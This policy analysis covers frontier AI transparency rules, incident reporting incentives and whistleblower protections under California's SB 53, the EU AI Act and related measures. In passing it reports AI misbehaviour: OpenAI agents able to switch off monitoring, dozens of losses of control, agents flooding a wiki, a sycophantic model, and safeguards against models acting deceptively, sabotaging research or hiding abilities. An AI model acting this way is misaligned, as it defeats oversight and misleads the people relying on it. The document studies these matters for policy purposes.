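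The public documents have two large gaps. A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is, because the duty begins when the company makes the model available to others. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the reason for each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years, but the Act does not require them to send it to the state.

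### Two documents at one company

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a voluntary safety policy and a separate framework written to meet legal requirements. Having two documents may affect how much the public learns when a company changes its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and, the news site Semafor reported, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse changes in that version.

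If only the compliance framework is legally binding, a company can weaken its voluntary policy without justifying the change. But a prosecutor could argue that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, whatever the company calls it, because SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks.

Having two documents also gives companies a way to manage legal risk. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, so each precise promise is a possible violation. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to put its firm commitments in the voluntary document and flexible ones in the binding one, which would make the legally required document less informative.

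### How researchers have scored the documents

Vagueness was already a problem before SB 53 took effect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

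Companies scored lowest on the things a regulator would most want to know. Most scored near zero on how they would identify risks nobody had yet thought of, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

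They scored only whether a commitment appeared in the document, not its quality or whether the company honoured it. They also took their ideal from a 2025 proposal by Siméon Campos, one of their co-authors, and others. A different ideal would have produced different scores, though probably not a high median. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes a compatible view, saying that the frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds and that outsiders have done little to assess compliance, partly because there are no standardised external audits.

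*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measure of openness, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages are not directly comparable, so the drop does not by itself show that developers became much more secretive as regulation approached. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new to the index, and two of them, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score, at 14.

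Participation also affects how much information becomes public. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, which revealed new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Mistral and Anthropic. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, which may partly reflect its decision not to participate.

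Even so, some of the decline is probably real. Meta took part and still lost 29 points, about half its score, while OpenAI lost 14. The clearest evidence is that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also reports that transparency declined in 2025, but it uses the same measurement. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reported the fall from 58 to 40 without mentioning that the indicators had changed.

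Wan and colleagues published the index in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and its website lists no later edition. It therefore cannot show whether the Act worked, and is more useful as a baseline. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use, and SB 53 requires them to disclose almost none of this. The Act's duties cover roughly ten of the 100 indicators, such as those on risk evaluations and protection against model theft. Companies could therefore comply fully with SB 53 and still have a low average score in a 2026 edition.

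Companies that had signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they were more open about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code helps, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders made their first serious attempt to hold a developer to its own framework within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about OpenAI's release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first model to reach that level. The Midas Project said the framework therefore required special safeguards against the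 model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it based its finding on proxy tests and its staff's judgment.

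The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When the state sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older laws rather than SB 53, so no court has yet had to interpret a framework under the Act.

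Published documents made this dispute possible, but OpenAI had published similar ones before SB 53. The Act added the threat of a penalty but gave nobody the job of deciding what an unclear commitment means, so in practice OpenAI interpreted its own rule. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that SB 53 asks a company only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was criticising OpenAI for failing to meet a low standard, but letting companies choose their own plans also made the complaint hard to settle. OpenAI could have rewritten the clause on the day of the release and published its reasons up to 30 days later.

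The episode did give legislators a useful, concrete example of a loosely worded commitment failing when outsiders tried to rely on it. In his September order, Newsom asked state agencies how to require independent verification of the frameworks, CalMatters reported. The stated reason was the wave of hacking incidents, so the complaint may not have influenced the order.

### Reports under the 2023 executive order

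The federal government tried confidential reporting before California did. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply information for national defence. The order required companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the Department of Commerce their plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. SB 53 later adopted the same computing threshold but no duty to report a training run, so California learns less about training runs than the federal government was meant to.

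The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used these powers to compel reports, especially of safety test results. That September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had run a pilot survey, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. The rule never became final, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Very little is known about what these reports contained. The department does not appear to have published a count, a list of companies or any general finding. The Defense Production Act lets companies ask for their answers to stay confidential, so the lack of published findings doesn't show whether officials found the reports useful or even read them. Officials may have used what they learned from their pilot survey when they drafted the quarterly reporting rule that followed. Otherwise the reports had no visible effect on later policy, and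 nothing in the order would have let the state legislators who wrote SB 53 read them.

A voluntary arrangement from the same period produced more public information. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, test their models before release. By the end of the year the institute and its British counterpart had published joint evaluations of a model from each company. The institutes could publish the results because they had done the testing themselves and the companies had agreed to publication.

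The order's history also shows that confidential information is easy to lose. A published framework stays online when a government changes, but a confidential file is useful only while the agency has staff who remember what is in it and are allowed to use it.

### Internal-use summaries in California

SB 53's summaries of the risks from internal use may be the most valuable information collected under the Act. Companies use their most capable models internally before anyone else has them, and several of the incidents that became public in 2026 involved models that the public could not use. Developers send Cal OES a summary every three months by default, but they may choose another reasonable schedule if they notify Cal OES in writing. A developer on the default schedule would have sent three by early December 2026, so Cal OES would hold about fifteen if all five developers in the table above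 followed it.

Companies largely decide what goes in a summary. The Act sets no minimum length or list of contents, and it does not define "internal use", so a developer might leave out what its agents did in training or testing. The duty is to summarise "any assessment", so a company that assessed little would have little to summarise. But a developer's framework must describe how it assesses internal risk, so one that made no assessments could be in breach of that requirement.

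Cal OES must limit the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Act lets Cal OES or the attorney general share incident reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it does not list the internal-use summaries among the materials they may share. Cal OES's annual report covers only critical safety incidents, according to its listing in State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

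The Act therefore does not provide for legislators to receive the summaries. They could question Cal OES at a hearing, as they did in August, and officials could describe a general pattern without naming a company. But a legislator who wanted to know whether internal risks had grown during 2026 would depend on what Cal OES was willing to say.

The public learned more about internal use from an arrangement that no law required. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information such as how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). xAI did not take part. In spring 2026, METR used this access for a published assessment of catastrophic risk. Officials and legislators outside Cal OES could read the assessment, but they could not read the summaries.

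### The European Commission's information requests

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to send providers of general-purpose AI models binding requests for documents or other information it needs to assess compliance with the AI Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A provider that does not comply, or that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

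Like Bonta's subpoena to OpenAI, a Commission request does not depend on an event that meets a legal definition. But the subpoena went to one company during an investigation, and the Commission can ask several companies the same question before anything has gone wrong, then compare their answers.

The Commission also starts with more on file, because developers must notify it when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, in addition to the frameworks and model reports they send under the code of practice. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but under the code developers publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

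The Act does not require the Commission to announce its information requests, so outsiders may not learn how many it has sent since August. Officials who receive the answers must protect trade secrets. Journalists can ask for documents under the EU's general rules on public access, but those rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. If the Commission later fined a company or proposed an amendment, it might reveal some of what it had learned.

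| Document | Who can read the full version | What the public or a legislature sees |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety frameworks and model reports | Anyone, apart from redactions | The same |
| SB 53 incident reports | Cal OES; it or the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, governor and other agencies | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Cal OES staff with a need to know | Nothing that the Act provides for |
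| Reports under the 2023 executive order | Federal officials | Nothing that the order provided for |
| EU code frameworks and model reports | The AI Office | Summaries, where necessary |
| Answers to EU information requests | Commission officials | Nothing automatically |

### Why a company might not report

A company that discovers a reportable incident can file a report or stay silent and hope that nobody finds out. Suppose reporting costs it c, a figure that includes lawyers' time and any harm the report later does to the company. Let F be the fine for failing to report, p the chance that the authorities find out anyway, and R any further loss from being caught hiding it, such as lost customers. For a company that cares only about money, reporting pays when

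c < p × (F + R)

In California, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Large developers under SB 53 have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Private citizens cannot sue over non-compliance (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

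The chance of detection is probably low for incidents that harm no one outside the company. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but its description of how the Act is enforced is accurate.

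In this invented example, filing a report costs a company $100,000 in staff and legal time and adds $400,000 to its expected losses in court, because opponents can quote the report. The table shows how likely detection must be for reporting to cost less than not reporting, if R is left out and the court always imposes the maximum fine.

| Arrangement | Cost of reporting | Maximum fine | Reporting pays if the chance of detection is above |
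|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | $500,000 | $1 million | 50% |
| Opponents cannot use the report in court | $100,000 | $1 million | 10% |
| Fine of $10 million | $500,000 | $10 million | 5% |
| Both changes | $100,000 | $10 million | 1% |

The $10 million figure was in the bill until its final amendments. The California Assembly's analysis lists the cut to $1 million among the changes made for the bill's opponents. In this example, the cut makes the required chance of detection ten times as high.

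Doubt about the definition weakens the incentive further. If there were only a 50% chance that a court would agree the event was a critical safety incident, the expected fine would halve, and under the enacted law reporting would not pay even if detection were certain. The Act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failures to report. A company that sincerely misread the definition could still be fined, and it might be hard to tell a sincere reading from a convenient one.

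One discovery can also lead to others. Suppose a company has hidden n reportable incidents, each with a separate 5% chance of coming to light, and that investigating any one of them uncovers the rest. The expected fine for each incident then rises from 0.05F to F × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). With ten hidden incidents, that is about $401,000 each, up from $50,000. With 14 or more, it exceeds the $500,000 cost of reporting, so the company would do better to report them all. California's inquiry into OpenAI roughly followed this pattern, as questions about one attack led to an admission of more than 80 losses of control. But most of those probably fell outside the legal definition of a reportable incident, so the fines under SB 53 might have been zero.

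R is likely to matter more than F for a large developer, because losing a government contract or provoking a stricter law could cost far more than $1 million. But R depends on the public caring about the concealment, and companies differ in ways the formula leaves out. Some employees would insist on reporting whatever the consequences, and a company that wants a reputation for safety may value an honest record for its own sake.

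The formula also shows why defenders of confidentiality have a reasonable case. Keeping reports secret lowers c because companies need not fear bad publicity, so officials may hear about more incidents. But journalists, researchers and most legislators hear about none of them. Whether confidentiality is worthwhile depends on what officials do with the reports.

### Admissions in court

A company's public statements can already be used against it in court. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its model GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" to support a claim that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. The court has yet to test that claim. OpenAI made the admission while explaining to the public why it had withdrawn an update to the model, and transparency laws are meant to encourage that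 kind of explanation.

California's rules of evidence generally let a party use an opponent's own statements against it. But a plaintiff cannot prove negligence by showing that the defendant made its product safer after an accident, partly because allowing that evidence would discourage companies from making repairs. SB 53 gives incident reports no similar protection. The exemption from public records requests stops a journalist from obtaining a report from Cal OES, but a plaintiff can still ask a court to order the company to hand over its own copy.

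Cal OES and the attorney general, who can seek penalties, may also share incident reports with other state agencies. A developer therefore has to assume that a prosecutor will read what it files. The short form the Act prescribes makes it easy to comply while admitting very little.

It is hard to tell whether this has made developers less candid, because the state's lawsuit, which quotes OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents, dates only from mid-November. OpenAI's earlier behaviour suggests that ordinary lawsuits don't stop a company from disclosing incidents. It published six smaller incidents in September, three months after the Lines complaint quoted its own statements against it, and it disclosed in October, after receiving a subpoena, that internal agents had been able to switch off monitoring. But by then OpenAI was under intense scrutiny and may have expected the facts to come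 out anyway. Companies that have not had an incident like the Hugging Face one have more to lose by disclosing first.

A careful company can make its reports look more reassuring than they should without lying. It can count its losses of control loosely, write fewer things down, or describe events in general terms. All three are hard to detect from outside.

Lawsuits over misleading statements can also make companies more candid, because they punish those that describe their safety work too favourably. But if companies expect an honest account of a failure to be the easiest evidence to use against them, they have a reason to say nothing.

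### Safe harbours and independent verification

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. In AI policy the term has usually meant protection for outsiders. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith, and Wan and colleagues include such a policy among their indicators. This policy would make problems more likely to be detected, because more people could look for them.

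A separate measure would protect developers that report incidents. A narrow version would stop the state and private plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts by other means. In the worked example, this lowers the break-even chance of detection from 50% to 10%, as would a fivefold increase in the fine. A wider version would also protect the developer from penalties for the incident. That could produce more reports, but a careless company could escape responsibility by filing quickly, and victims would lose compensation in exchange for information they might never see.

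Even the narrow version disadvantages victims. In a case like the wiki incident, where outsiders had to reconstruct what the agents did, the developer's own account might be the best evidence available. Legislators could limit the harm by protecting only reports that were filed on time and did not leave out facts the developer knew.

Independent verification makes it more likely that somebody finds what a company has not reported. It also addresses the problem behind the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, because a reviewer could judge whether a company's reading of its own framework was reasonable. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* rates SB 53's accountability provisions as vague, largely because the Act requires no independent audit, and describes the Act as providing "disclosure of intentions".

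In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues proposed that an outside party verify whether a company is following its own framework. They expected such reviews to improve compliance and give outsiders some assurance, but also to cost money and create security risks, because reviewers would see sensitive information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which cites the proposal, discusses the stronger idea of assessors who work inside a developer. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators and OpenAI pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported.

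California's November proposals would require companies to undergo independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), and the state has also passed laws on who may act as a verifier. The proposals also include baseline standards set by the state. These matter because a reviewer who checks a company only against its own framework can find few violations if the framework promises little. With frameworks like those Stelling and colleagues scored, many reviewers would be unable to say whether the company had kept its commitments.

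A reviewer that the company chooses and pays may hesitate to report something that would lose it the next contract, and one that relies on voluntary access, as METR did, can lose that access. A legal right of entry would secure access but would not make the reviewer financially independent of the company. Legislators also have to decide who reads the results. A full audit report that goes only to Cal OES would reveal some unreported incidents to the agency, but, as with the internal-use summaries, the Legislature would learn nothing from it unless the law provided for officials to pass on what they found.

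## What whistleblower protections have brought out

A developer writes its own incident reports and risk summaries, so an employee may be the only person who can tell the state what it left out. Employees may know of incidents the company decided not to report, warnings managers overruled, and safety framework promises the company did not keep. When OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, it revealed an internal disagreement that SB 53's incident form does not cover.

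Insiders have revealed a good deal about frontier developers since 2024, but the known disclosures went through the press, an open letter, a resignation, Congress or, in one case, a financial regulator. Nobody has publicly traced any of them to a channel that an AI law set up. California and the EU both have such channels but keep reports confidential, so officials may hold information that is not public.

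A reporting channel is protected if a law specifies who may report, what they may report and to whom, and forbids employers to punish them for reporting. The report normally goes to an official who can investigate, and the public may never hear of it. An employee who leaks gives information to a journalist, usually anonymously and in breach of a confidentiality agreement. The public learns of it quickly, but officials cannot easily question the source. Officials can question someone who resigns publicly, but that person no longer has access to the company's systems, and a contract may still limit what they can say. An open letter spreads the risk among its signatories, but it can include only what they all agree to sign, usually a shared opinion rather than an account of a particular incident.

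### California's terms

SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to California's Labor Code. It protects "covered employees", whom the text archived by AGORA defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They may report information if they have reasonable cause to believe either of two things:

- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk;
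- the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

Covered employees may report the problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. They may also call a hotline that an older law required the attorney general to run, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill.

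The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to the government, not just employees covered by SB 53. This protects employees who report a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, or a frontier developer for missing a required incident report. Only employees covered by SB 53 are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law.

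Whistleblower reports could fill two gaps in company reporting. Nobody outside a company reviews its decision that an event falls below the reporting threshold, but an employee who reasonably believes the decision was unlawful can now tell the attorney general. An employee could also have told the state whether OpenAI had put in place the safeguards at issue in the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

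Large developers must also give covered employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly updates especially important because they show directors what employees are worried about. But the information stays inside the company, which decides what to do with it. The company may also be able to work out who complained, since few people can use the channel and the Act does not explicitly forbid trying to identify them.

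If a developer punishes a whistleblower and the case goes to court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted the same way without the report.

From 1 January 2027 the attorney general must produce an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the covered employees' reports the office has reviewed. The individual reports have the same confidentiality as developers' incident reports, and officials may share them with the same parts of government. The annual count will probably understate insider disclosures, because the Act does not require it to include reports from employees without a safety role, complaints that stayed inside a company, or reports that went only to a federal authority.

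### How the final amendments narrowed the protections

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected far more people. The California Legislature's analysis of one version refers to protections for employees and contractors who report risks or breaches. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), a San Francisco Public Press investigation, found that board members and corporate officers could also have qualified, and that amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the protection to employees in safety roles. The California report that SB 53 drew on had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

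Sunny Gandhi, whose advocacy group Encode co-sponsored SB 53, told Winshell that companies had warned of bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. He said that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly. The concern about trade secrets is weaker because the bill protects only disclosures inside the company or to government, not statements to the press. A contractor who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would reveal little to competitors. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he could not recall the reasons for the late changes.

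SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors. This is a serious omission because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, developers often hire contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations. An outside tester may be the first to see a model behave dangerously, and SB 53 does not stop the developer from ending that tester's contract for telling the state.

Under SB 53, any employee can report a violation, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Covered employees can also report dangers that meet the definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns foreseeable harm. The statute therefore does not support Winshell's report that, apart from predictions of a catastrophe, it protects employees only once a safety problem has caused death or injury. Deaths and injuries appear in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines which employees are covered. The Act requires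 reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof, although Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need a crystal ball to prove that a risk would cause enough damage.

The threshold is still very high. An employee who expects a model to contribute to 49 deaths does not clearly qualify, and neither does one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Employees would have to estimate a harm that even safety researchers find hard to quantify, and would risk their careers if a court disagreed. The Institute for Law & AI worries that this will discourage employees from coming forward.

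A developer that punishes a whistleblower also faces a state penalty of at most $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for a large developer that breaks SB 53's other rules. A successful lawsuit could cost the company much more, but commentators differ on how much an employee could recover. The Institute for Law & AI expects existing Labor Code remedies, including damages, to apply. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds the remedies ambiguous because the law's text does not specify compensation or back pay. She adds that SB 53 allows agreements that send disputes to private arbitration, so a company could punish an employee without the public learning about the case.

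### Other jurisdictions

New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". According to the Institute for Law & AI, the law also covers contractors, and significant harm to one person is enough to qualify. Employees of a developer in New York are therefore protected when they report a much wider range of risks than employees in California. Illinois's whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027.

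The EU's AI Office launched its reporting tool on 24 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Office launches whistleblower tool to report AI Act breaches*. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who may use it. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. This is an advantage over an anonymous letter because officials can test an account before relying on it. Members of the public must identify themselves to use a separate complaints tool, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

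For its first eight months, the Commission's whistleblower tool was open, but its users had no legal protection from retaliation under the AI Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) reported at the launch that this protection would begin on 2 August 2026 under the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reported that the Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's encryption.

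The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five co-sponsors from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a developer's failure to deal with a danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider it the strongest current proposal, largely because it covers "substantial and specific" dangers without requiring a minimum number of deaths. The bill would not pay rewards, unlike the US programme for people who report securities fraud.

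The bill has wide support but has not passed. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

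A competing House proposal could weaken existing protections as well as add new ones. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections and a three-year ban on state laws governing model development. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, and that Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Whether California's whistleblower chapter survives would depend on how Congress worded the ban.

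Some AI employees may already have federal whistleblower protection. National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026) explains that two older statutes protect employees of federal contractors who tell members of Congress about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all worked with the Defense Department. On 20 November President Trump ordered contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. The order does not change employees' rights, but managers may be unsure what to do when an employee has spoken to Congress.

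| Source of protection | Who may use it | What they may report | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees in safety roles | Catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | In force |
| California's general law | Any employee | Violations of law, including SB 53 | In force |
| New York's general law | Employees and contractors | Substantial and specific dangers; violations of law | In force |
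| EU Whistleblower Directive | People with a professional link to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act | In force for AI since 2 August 2026 |
| US federal contractor laws | Employees of contractors and subcontractors | Misconduct on contracts; substantial and specific dangers | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations and substantial dangers | Pending |

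### What insiders have disclosed since 2024

The best-known disclosure concerned the agreements that kept insiders quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. William Saunders, another former employee, told a Senate hearing that September that the agreement also barred people from saying they had signed it.

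In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The letter did not reveal a particular incident.

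In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from talking to regulators. Securities law already protected this complaint because it was about contracts that interfered with whistleblowing, but it would not have protected most complaints about a dangerous model.

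SB 53 would have only partly helped these people. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from going to the attorney general, but a company can still ask a departing employee not to criticise it in public, which is what Kokotajlo objected to. His case became known without any AI law, so it cannot count in favour of one under the test for additional information. But it does suggest that information from insiders can influence legislation, since SB 53's ban addresses a practice that insiders had exposed.

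OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns. SB 53 had just taken effect, but child safety concerns would rarely involve a catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. If the Act had protected her objections, and she had shown that they contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove its explanation.

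Other insiders left voluntarily or criticised company policy openly. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig wrote in the New York Times that she had resigned from OpenAI over its introduction of advertising, and Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published a resignation letter about his wider worries. That month employees of Google and OpenAI also signed a letter urging their companies to refuse military demands over surveillance and autonomous weapons. These statements showed what employees thought about decisions that were already largely public, but contained little that a regulator could investigate.

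The closest thing to a revealed incident is Reuters' report in September that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks about the agents on the German wiki. Somebody close to the company must have told reporters. An employee who had gone to the attorney general instead could not have been sure of protection, because a flood of posts on an obscure wiki is hard to connect with mass casualties.

| Disclosure | What it revealed | Route | Whistleblower law used |
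|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, 2024 | OpenAI's exit agreements | Press | None |
| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | Effect of confidentiality agreements | Open letter | None |
| Complaint about OpenAI's contracts, July 2024 | Alleged obstacles to contacting regulators | Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities law |
| Saunders's testimony, September 2024 | Loss of equity and secrecy about the agreements | Senate hearing | No AI law |
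| Dismissal at OpenAI, January 2026 | An executive's objections | Internal complaint, then press | None known |
| Resignations and employee letter, February 2026 | Criticism of company policy | Public statements | None known |
| OpenAI's knowledge of the wiki incident, September 2026 | How long leaders had known | Press | None known |
| Reports to California's attorney general under SB 53 | Unknown | Confidential | SB 53, if any exist |
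| Reports to the EU's AI Office | Unknown | Confidential | EU directive, for reports since August 2026 |

Nothing is publicly known about the last two rows. California has not published a number of reports, and the Commission's page on its tool does not give one. OpenAI employees may or may not have helped Bonta's investigators before the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control. The attorney general's first annual summary may give the number of reports that covered employees made in 2026, but an anonymised total is unlikely to show whether any of them helped the OpenAI inquiry.

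Counting disclosures also understates the effect of confidential reports, because a successful one may lead to a correction that nobody hears about. The Institute for Law & AI argued in its comments on the California report that whistleblower protection is a light-touch way to give government access to vital information about risks. That may be right, but so far the only public evidence for it is the law's design, as there are no known results.

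### Whether protection works without any reports

Defenders can argue that a whistleblower law has much of its effect before anyone uses it. A company that knows its employees can safely report a broken promise may keep the promise, or file an incident report it would otherwise have withheld. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of urgent incidents, which developers must report within 24 hours. Employees can go to the attorney general if a developer misses that deadline, so the developer has a reason to tell them when it has reported an incident, so that they don't report it needlessly. Employees would then know more about incidents even if none of them ever reported one.

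The size of this effect depends on how many people know about a problem. In this invented example, 10 employees and 30 contractors know about an incident that a company should have reported. Each person with legal protection has an independent 5% chance of telling the state, and people without protection never do. If only employees are protected, the chance that somebody tells the state is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If contractors are protected too, it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. In the earlier example of a company deciding whether to report, the company was better off staying silent unless the chance of detection was above 50%. Protecting contractors would therefore lead this company to file its own report, even if no contractor ever contacted the state.

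The real effect could be smaller because people in the same team influence one another, which makes it more likely that all 40 keep quiet than if each decided independently. A company could also respond by telling fewer people. If only three employees knew, the chance of a report would fall to about 14%, and the company's own safety staff would be less able to learn from the incident.

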